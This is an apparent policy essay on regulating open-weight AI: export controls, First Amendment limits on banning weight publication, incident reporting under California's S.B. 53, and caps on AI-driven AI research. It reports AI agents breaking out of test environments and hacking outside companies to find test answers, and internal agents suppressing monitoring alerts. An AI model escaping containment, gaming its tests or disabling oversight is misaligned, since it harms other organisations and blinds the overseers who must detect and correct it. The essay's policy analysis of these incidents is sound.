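In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes compares three policies. If a government only restricts access, users turn to informal channels, offshore hosts and smuggled chips, which are harder to monitor. If it also subsidises access through monitored clouds, more users stay where auditors can see them, though people who want to avoid oversight will still leave. Gomes prefers a third policy, which leaves the weights open and puts the controls in hardware.

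The argument is much weaker for a new model, because weights that the developer never published can't spread through hidden channels unless someone steals them. People who wanted that model would have to use the hosted version or choose an open model instead.

That other model would probably be Chinese, which is a more troubling form of displacement. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open development might not slow China at all and would spread Chinese models around the world. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, so they will adapt whatever is available, which may have weaker safeguards. In one test that TechRepublic describes, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

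The difference is small for a skilled attacker, since an open American model's refusals are just as easy to remove. It matters more to ordinary users, who rarely alter a model, and to businesses that build on one without testing it.

The argument is a good reason not to ban American open models in general. It is much weaker against a rule covering only the few most dangerous ones, because American developers could still publish everything below the threshold and customers would still have American models to choose from. A third Just Security article takes roughly this position, calling for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, instead of a ban.

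Hardware controls are also an odd remedy for the problem Gomes describes. The paper emphasises that people increasingly run small models on their own machines, and chip controls have the least influence there. The second policy, monitored access for researchers and poorer countries, seems more promising. It requires no new chips and would give lawful users a reason to stay on monitored systems.

### China's draft export controls

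The objection about foreign models assumes that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing their best work, which they may not do. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

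China's outright prohibitions on AI exports are fairly narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The broader proposed controls target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

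AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover running restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' access through a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft as distinguishing between transferring technology and providing access to it. American officials did not make this distinction in June, when they treated access to two hosted Anthropic models as an export.

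A new model isn't public until its developer uploads it, so the first upload of a restricted model would apparently need one of the simplified licences, while later copies would not. If the final text works this way, China will have something close to a permit for open release, which the American laws and the FRONTIER Act lack.

The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). It quotes the consultant Leonhard Xu, who cautions that an export control usually isn't an export ban. But since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

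There were earlier signs of a change. In July, Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls that could alter how Chinese developers release weights. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading technology. Companies are also setting their own conditions. Just Security notes that Kimi K3's copyright licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first.

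Chinese open releases seem more likely to be delayed by some months than to stop. Moonshot and Zhipu published strong models in the second half of 2026, and a simplified licence suggests that Beijing wants such releases to continue under supervision.

### How much time a domestic limit gains

Suppose that a closed model reaches some dangerous capability in month 0. The best domestic open model would match it after *d* months, and the best foreign one after *f* months. Without a limit, the public gets the capability from whichever comes first. If the government stops the domestic release, the public has to wait for the foreign one:

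delay = *f* − *d*, or zero if *d* is larger than *f*

If the foreign model becomes available in month 6 (*f* = 6) and the domestic one is ready in month 2 (*d* = 2), the limit delays public access to the capability by four months. If the domestic model is not ready until month 8 (*d* = 8), the foreign one has already been available for two months, and the limit causes no delay.

| Domestic lag (*d*) | *f* = 4 | *f* = 6 | *f* = 7 |
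|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5 months | None | 1 month | 2 months |
| 8 months | None | None | None |

The columns span AISI's range. At *d* = 5, the uncertainty in that estimate alone decides whether the rule achieves anything.

For the United States, *d* is probably larger than *f* at the moment, because the strongest open models are Chinese. An American ban would therefore burden domestic developers without delaying anything. A duty to test would still be worthwhile, since defenders would learn what to expect. But if a single leading closed laboratory published a recent model, *d* could fall to a month or two overnight, and a limit would protect against that. Suppose the chance of such a release is 20%, with *d* = 2, and otherwise *d* = 8. With *f* = 6, the expected delay from the limit is 0.2 × 4 months, or a little over three weeks.

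The foreign lag, *f*, can also change. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and obtained advanced chips both directly and through Thailand. If he is right, stopping distillation and smuggling would lengthen *f*, and might gain more time than any rule on domestic publication. China's licensing could also lengthen *f*, while a strong American open model could shorten it by giving foreign laboratories something to build on. If *f* grew by three months to 9, the limit would gain seven months at *d* = 2 and still gain one month at *d* = 8.

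#### Using the months

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In four months, a software company could use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own code and get most customers to install the update. The delay protects very little if the safeguards on closed models block defenders, a risk the Hugging Face incident illustrates. A government that restricts open release should therefore also make sure that vetted defenders can use the closed model without those safeguards.

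A short delay helps less against engineered disease. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their screening in a few months, but a new vaccine would probably not be ready in time.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations in June 2026 to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) interpreted this as an admission that governments can no longer confine the capabilities behind such attacks to well-meaning users, and wrote that open models had closed the gap. AISI's measurements a month later suggest that the claim about open models was slightly premature.

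### International coordination on release

An agreement would change the calculation by removing the next developer in line. Suppose that *d* = 8 and *f* = 6, and that the best open model from anywhere outside the United States and China would take 12 months:

| Who holds back | When the capability becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 6 | None |
| United States only | Month 6 | None |
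| China only | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Both | Month 12 | 6 months |

The American limit adds four months here only if China also restricts releases. Each country has more reason to restrict its own releases if the other does the same. This is a good reason to draft a domestic limit that takes effect, or becomes stricter, when another country adopts a comparable one.

A promise not to publish is also fairly easy to check. Governments can't see most training runs, but anyone can download a published model and test it. Anonymous uploads are harder to deal with because a government could deny that the weights came from one of its companies.

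The most ambitious proposals cover much more than release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear energy. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier models, which could eventually include official approval before deployment. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. To support this, manufacturers would give every chip a unique identity and register it, and inspectors would audit chips at random. Gomes also wants an international body comparable to the IAEA, mainly to oversee attestation.

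Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan relies on access to chips as the reward for joining, which may be worth less each year as China tries to replace foreign chips with its own. Belfield also assumes that dangerous models will still need enormous training runs, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if they didn't.

Hedlin is more concerned with how the two largest powers could reach a deal. If only China has frontier open models, an American proposal to restrict them looks like an attempt to cripple a competitor. Hedlin therefore wants the US government to pay tens of billions of dollars to domestic developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, so that both sides would have something to give up. But this would also reduce *d*. Until there was an agreement, the world would have more open models that were highly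 capable, and the result would depend on how strict the safety criteria were.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to start discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China Money Network reports. A modest first step would be a shared duty to notify both governments two months before a major open release and give them the results of the worst-case tests. Software companies could then start repairs before the weights were public, and neither country would have to give up its right to publish.

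## Legal limits on restricting publication

Developers required to notify governments could still publish. If the United States forbade some releases, developers would probably sue at once, mainly under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction.

Hosting a model is a continuing service, so a law can require the host to check customers, keep records and secure its servers, much as other laws require of banks. Someone who publishes weights gives information to the public, and a law that forbids this looks more like censorship. But blocking a hosted model altogether can also raise this concern, because it cuts users off from what the model would have written. Even disclosure requirements can lead to free speech claims, because courts usually treat a law that dictates what a company must say as regulation of content, as an article in Lawfare explains.

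### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) takes the standard from that case to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, so it carries less authority than Mark implies, but a government lawyer would still have to address it.

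The closest precedent for banning the publication of dangerous technical information is from 1979, when a federal district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what were supposedly instructions for building a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ever reviewed the order. A ban on open release could fail in the same way if a comparable model appeared abroad while the ban was being litigated.

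A permit system doesn't ban publication outright, but it still makes people ask before they speak. Mark, whose paper Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised, calls a permit for open release an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept these only with four safeguards, which come largely from a 1965 case on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
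- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Licensing usually requires the applicant to show that an activity is safe. If model weights are speech, the government would instead have to show that a release is dangerous, so the permit would work like an emergency power to block releases, combined with a waiting period.

The Supreme Court has relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on what people say, such as permits for large events in a Chicago park. Mark thinks a licence based on neutral safety tests might qualify. Even the park permit needed standards that a court could review.

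*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Its advice on standards, deadlines and court review is good, because a competent licensing system needs them anyway. Placing the burden of proof on the government is harder to accept, because a legislature that does so will have to allow some releases that worry its own experts.

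### Whether weights are speech

The argument that weights are speech rests mostly on disputes from around 2000 about software. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A computer then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that it runs.

| Case | What the dispute was about | What the appeals court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Posting encryption source code online | The source code was speech, and the government could not require a licence to publish it |
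| *Junger* (2000) | Exporting encryption source code | Source code is speech, though courts should also consider what it does |
| *Corley* (2001) | Distributing a program that unlocks DVDs | The code was speech, but a ban was lawful because it targeted what the program did |

*Bernstein* is the most famous of the three cases but the weakest precedent, because the court withdrew its opinion so that more of its judges could rehear it, and the government settled with Daniel Bernstein before they could rule. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the slogan "code is speech" goes far beyond the decision, which held only that something can be both code and speech.

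Rozenshtein mainly argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. A skilled engineer learns nothing from reading a model's billions of weights without running the model or analysing them by computer. Giving people the weights does help them understand the model, but if that made the weights speech, everything would be speech. In an example Rozenshtein borrows from the law professor Orin Kerr, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock, but nobody thinks this makes the padlock speech.

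Mark also concludes that weights resemble object code and are unlikely to count as speech, while the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss probably do. A law that restricted weights but not papers or source code would therefore avoid the part of AI development with the best claim to protection. But Mark overstates the precedent in saying that the *Bernstein* court declined to protect object code. As Rozenshtein explains, the court expressly left that question open, and the lower court had held that object code was protected.

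Other writers start from what a model produces. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) relies on *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech". Özden reasons that a company is also expressing something when it writes down its values and trains a model on them.

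These arguments are stronger against a ban on hosting than against a ban on publishing weights. If the developer still offers the model through its servers, users can receive all of the model's output, and the developer's editorial choices reach the public intact. Rozenshtein points out that most people who use AI never need the weights. The arguments would be much stronger if a government forbade both kinds of access, or if it stopped a developer from publishing weights when the developer could not afford to host the model.

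Scholars disagree even about whether a model's outputs are protected speech. Salib argues that they aren't, because no protected speaker is communicating, and would give models the weaker protection that applies to tools such as loudspeakers. Mark thinks courts would probably protect outputs as the user's own speech, amplified by a tool. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision on social media, *Moody v. NetChoice*, hasn't settled the question. Barthold relies on it for the right to editorial control, but according to *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, almost every justice in that case expressed doubt that using AI tools counts as protected speech.

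The purpose of a release may matter more than the file. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could check and extend an experiment, which is close to what Bernstein was doing. A company that publishes a model to sell more cloud computing has a weaker claim to be taking part in scientific discussion. Rozenshtein also allows that someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing the protest and went no further than that interest required.

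### What the government would have to prove

If a court decided that weights were speech, the government could still defend its rule, but the legal test would depend on whether the rule targeted content. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably closely.

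Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights is content-neutral because it depends on what the weights do, not what they express. *Corley* supports this, as does the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. Sidley's *SCOTUS in Session* describes that decision as upholding a law that could have shut down a whole platform for speech. The Court found the law content-neutral and accepted the government's national security reasons, though it tried to keep the ruling narrow.

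Evaluators test a language model by reading its answers, so a rule that forbids publication if the model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen depends on the content of text. Mark accepts that a court might apply strict scrutiny to such a rule. A legislature could avoid this with a compute threshold, which is plainly content-neutral, but the threshold would also block the publication of harmless models and so serve its purpose less precisely. A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide whose models must be tested, and to limit the tests to a few named dangers.

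Mark cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that a law can survive strict scrutiny. There the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. The comparison helps with the question of how certain a danger must be, but it is less convincing on publication, because the law in *Holder* covered help given directly to known groups, while a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone.

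Foreign models can also make it harder to show that a rule is narrowly tailored. A court may doubt that the rule serves a compelling interest if people can already download an equally dangerous model from a Chinese developer. Evidence of marginal risk would therefore matter in court as well as in the release decision. A regulator that had compared the model only with the best closed models would struggle to defend its order.

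### What an agency can do without a new law

An agency needs authority from Congress to restrict anything. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The most important obstacle is the major questions doctrine. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark has no doubt that licensing AI models would count as a major question, and finds no agency with the power to require it. The Defense Production Act, which an earlier executive order on AI relied on, would be a strange basis for keeping a model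 from the public because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

A ruling in February 2026 also made emergency powers look weaker. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, 2026, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*), even though it does let the president regulate imports. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect delegated powers well beyond trade but considers the future of the major questions doctrine unsettled. The dissenters wouldn't apply the doctrine to a national security statute, a position that Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, finds inconsistent with their earlier votes. An order against open release would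 almost certainly rest on national security, so this disagreement could decide a challenge to it.

#### The exemption for published information

Export controls are the most obvious existing power, since the Commerce Department used them against two hosted models in June 2026, but they are poorly suited to restricting open release. The export regulations generally don't apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction, including a file posted on a public website. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models but, as Gomes notes, did not cover models with published weights. The Commerce Department announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule.

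The exemption plainly covers weights that are already public, but it is less certain to cover the first upload. The government could argue that a private file is still controlled when someone sends it abroad, and the developer could reply that posting the file is what makes it exempt. The department would have to change the regulation to win this argument reliably. It made such a change in 2020, when it removed the exemption for computer files that let a machine make the frame or receiver of a gun.

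A similar rule for model weights would raise a First Amendment problem. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so officials can act quickly. But under the prior-restraint cases, a licensing requirement for publication must provide prompt court review, and the *Bernstein* judges found the encryption licensing rules defective partly because they did not.

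Under a new statute, the ordinary rulemaking procedure might be too slow. According to Mark, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment typically takes 30 to 60 days, and a final review can take up to 90 more. The total could reach 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, so the criteria could be out of date before they took effect. Mark wants Congress to exempt AI licensing from both the White House review and public comment. Exempting only the technical updates would be safer than exempting the whole rule, because a court is more likely to trust criteria that outsiders have had a chance to criticise.

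### Fair treatment of a refused developer

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. This protection covers only what a person is already entitled to. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract ended had no right to a hearing, because he hoped for a renewal but was not entitled to one. A developer that has never had permission to publish is in a similar position. A developer that loses an existing licence has a better claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before suspending a driving licence. Mark therefore recommends that the statute specify when a developer's entitlement begins, and that licences expire unless renewed.

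Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Because publication can't be undone, this test favours holding the weights back until after the hearing. In emergencies, courts have also let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards, for example when seizing diseased food.

A developer might also demand compensation under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. According to another Lawfare article, such claims could become a serious barrier to AI regulation, though it is unclear whether intellectual property counts as "private property" for this purpose. A claim against a limit on publication alone looks weak, because the developer keeps its weights and can still sell hosted access.

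### Whether federal law would override state rules

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. If Congress allowed a model's publication and said that no state could forbid it, a state ban would be invalid. Without such wording, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant its rule to be a minimum that states could add to or the only rule.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on use or deployment. Publishing weights comes after development, and California's law counts making a model available for others to modify as deployment, so a state limit on open release would have had a good chance of surviving. Yet a document from Representative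 Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although those laws also cover deployment. A federal bill should explicitly state who may regulate the publication of weights.

Until Congress acts, a state could try to restrict publication. The First Amendment binds states too, and a developer could also argue that one state was regulating the internet for the whole country. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for pork.

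### What no court has decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Several narrower questions also seem to be open:

- whether a test for dangerous capabilities makes a release rule content-based
- whether a catastrophe that experts predict, but nobody has seen, can justify a prior restraint
- whether the export exemption covers the first upload of a model
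- whether a developer has a property right in releasing its model.

The most relevant pending case may help only indirectly. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, as Masnick reports at Techdirt. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the federal appeals court's review may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. Such a ruling would matter to a developer facing claims over a derivative model, but it wouldn't decide whether a government can stop the original release.

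### A checklist for drafters

A restriction on open release has a better chance of surviving a challenge if:

- Congress authorises it in a statute that mentions the publication of weights.
- It leaves research papers, source code and hosted access alone.
- It applies only to models that fail worst-case tests for a few named dangers, and never depends on the opinions in a model's answers.
- The agency publishes its criteria before anyone has to apply.
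- The agency must decide by a firm deadline, or ask a court for more time while the weights stay private.
- The agency has to prove the danger, and to record its test results and its comparison with models that people can already download.
- The developer gets a hearing and a quick court decision.
- Each refusal expires unless the agency renews it on current evidence.
- The statute says whether states can add limits of their own.

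## Checking the whole regime for gaps

A limit on open release could satisfy every item on that checklist and still leave most of the danger in place, because a frontier model can lead to severe harm by at least five routes, and four of them don't involve open release. A legislator can look for gaps by listing the routes and checking which rules would reduce the risk from each.

| Route to severe harm | Limit on open release | Tests before release | Weight security | Internal-use rules | Incident reporting | Emergency stop |
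|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses published weights | Yes | Yes, if testers retrain the model | No | No | Only if outsiders report it | Only before publication |
| Someone misuses hosted access | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals the weights | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only if the developer notices | No |
| Developer loses control of a model during internal use | No | Usually too late | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
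| AI builds stronger AI | No | Usually too late | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A limit on open release directly addresses only the misuse of published weights. Indirectly, it also denies attackers an open model they could study for weaknesses in similar closed ones, and it gives foreign laboratories less to build on. But stolen weights become more valuable when nobody can download a comparable model.

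Officials can't stop a danger they don't know about, so the emergency stop leaves a gap even though it seems to cover almost everything. For anything that happens inside a company, they depend on the company, its staff or a victim to tell them. If a legislature creates a stop power without incident reporting, officials will rarely be able to use it in time.

### Protecting the weights from theft

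California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they stop employees and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law sets no minimum standard, so a company with mediocre security can comply by describing its measures accurately and following them. A stricter law could require the developer to hire a skilled team to try to steal the weights and to report the result to the regulator.

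The size of the weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. At 300 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under an hour. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. The limit has to leave room for the model's answers, but 10 gigabytes is enough for roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so the rules also have to cover insiders.

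A developer that plans to offer only hosted access will normally test only the hosted product, so nobody knows what a thief could turn the model into. Worst-case tests are therefore worth requiring for the most capable hosted models too. Filtering the training data also helps limit what a thief could do with a stolen model.

### What happens inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that S.B. 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. That report comes too late to help if something goes wrong during internal use.

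Under a separate provision for internal use, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed them from public view in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There is a decent case for secrecy, because a frank assessment could help a thief or a rival, but it leaves a single office to notice that an assessment is poor.

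Employees are the other source of information, and legislators weakened that source too. They removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Leaving out contractors looks like a mistake. A contractor's error let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during security testing, so contractors may well be the first to see a problem of this kind.

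#### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent running on its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for state legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), reports that the agent was looking for the answers to the test OpenAI had set it. The agent took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13 and got into accounts on several other services before Hugging Face detected it. OpenAI had released one of the two models involved and was still keeping the other private.

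Newspapers called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says OpenAI gave the agent a task and it cheated. His description is probably better, but it isn't reassuring, because it means an ordinary goal was enough to produce a serious attack on another company without a human attacker or hostile instruction.

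After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Neither a rule about publishing weights nor a release licence would have prevented any of this, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions for the test, and evaluators have to do the same when they test how dangerous an open model could become at worst. A law that requires worst-case tests should therefore regulate how developers run them. Sensible requirements would include an outside check of the test environment before the test begins, and a person on duty who can shut it down.

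### What developers have to report

S.B. 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged the Hugging Face break-in to be below the threshold for a report.

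The gap arose during negotiations in 2025, when legislators narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that actually result in harm. The Assembly's background paper summarises the reportable incidents as ones that lead to death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent can spend days inside another company's servers without causing any of these. The public learned about this incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to describe it, and another company might not.

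A reporting threshold based on harm works for accidents that are common and individually small, because officials can learn from the early ones, but it works badly for catastrophes, because the first report may be about the catastrophe itself. Officials could instead list behaviour that developers must report whether or not it causes harm, such as a model entering a system without permission, disabling its monitoring or copying its own weights.

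Assessing these reports seems affordable, though companies could object that trivial ones would overwhelm officials. If five developers each filed 200 reports a year, and each report took half a day to assess, the work would take 500 working days, or a little over two full-time staff. Picking out the few reports that matter is harder, and requires staff who understand the models.

Open models need a different arrangement for reporting incidents, because the developer can't see what people do with them. Victims, cloud companies and sellers of synthetic DNA are more likely to notice misuse. California lets members of the public file incident reports too, and a legislature could go further by requiring reports from businesses that host open models.

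Legislators also need a way to correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, November 2025) argued that a federal version of the law would have to let an agency change which incidents developers report, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. The Hugging Face incident eight months later supports this argument. California can at least amend its own law fairly quickly, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it.

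In the meantime, the state has turned to older law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that on November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

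The complaint also mentions OpenAI's discovery, reported in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Monitoring is the main way a company learns of an incident, so a model that can disable it may also defeat the reporting rule.

### The first year of S.B. 53

The fullest assessment of the law so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The title describes the law's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check their claims. Since the law passed, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

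Ziosi and colleagues support the law but describe it as a first step. They find that California still has to:

- build up the organisations and methods that can evaluate models and check companies' assessments
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

They add that the state's early decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its approach for years. Those decisions also matter outside the state because New York and Illinois have enacted their own rules on frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

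The parts of the law that rely on developers' word are in place, but the parts that verify it are still weak. An accusation from September shows how the two are meant to work together. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this may have broken S.B. 53. Outsiders could spot the problem because the commitment was public, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

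Rishi Bommasani, a lead author on the state-commissioned study behind the law, told CalMatters (2025) that its practical impact would depend heavily on enforcement and on the responsible agencies' resources. Outsiders still have little evidence for judging that impact, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce annual anonymized summaries of the incident reports until January 2027.

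### Limiting AI that builds stronger AI

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs its own successor, which may then design a stronger one. A developer could let this happen entirely on its own servers. Rules that apply at release would not protect the public until the last model in the series was ready.

On November 18, 2026, California proposed a power to cap it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also recommends state safety standards, wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and an emergency shutdown power. The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement gives no figure for the cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI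 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A cap must apply to something measurable. The governor's office defines self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a law copied this definition, a company could easily avoid it by having one engineer approve each step.

Two bills introduced on December 7 are more specific. Zvi describes A.B. 1 as a tougher S.B. 53, with evaluators working inside the companies, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and self-improvement on the list of catastrophic risks. S.B. 27 deals with the speed of AI research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain its two main limits, which would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model above 10^25 operations:

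- Only a set percentage of the developer's computing power could go to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate AI research.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want AI development to slow down, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors. Zvi also supports it, but says the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been a reason to oppose it a year earlier.

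The percentage cap is the weaker of the two limits. Under a 50% cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 50,000 for research. If it doubled its chips, it could use 100,000 and speed up its research without breaking the rule. A cap on the total would avoid this but would be harder to set.

The waiting period gives testers time to examine a model before its developer uses it to help build a successor. It protects against the risks of internal use, much as a pre-release evaluation protects the public. The law would have to ban publishing the weights during that period. Otherwise, smaller companies could download the model and use it for AI research while its developer was still waiting.

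Both limits share the usual weakness of state law. They can't bind a foreign laboratory, and Congress could override them.

### Why more layers may not mean more safety

Regulators often defend a regime with several layers on the grounds that one will catch what another misses. Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose that a hosted model has four safeguards: filtered training data, trained refusals, account checks and monitoring. Each fails in 10% of serious attempts at misuse. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one safeguard makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all four fail is:

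0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases

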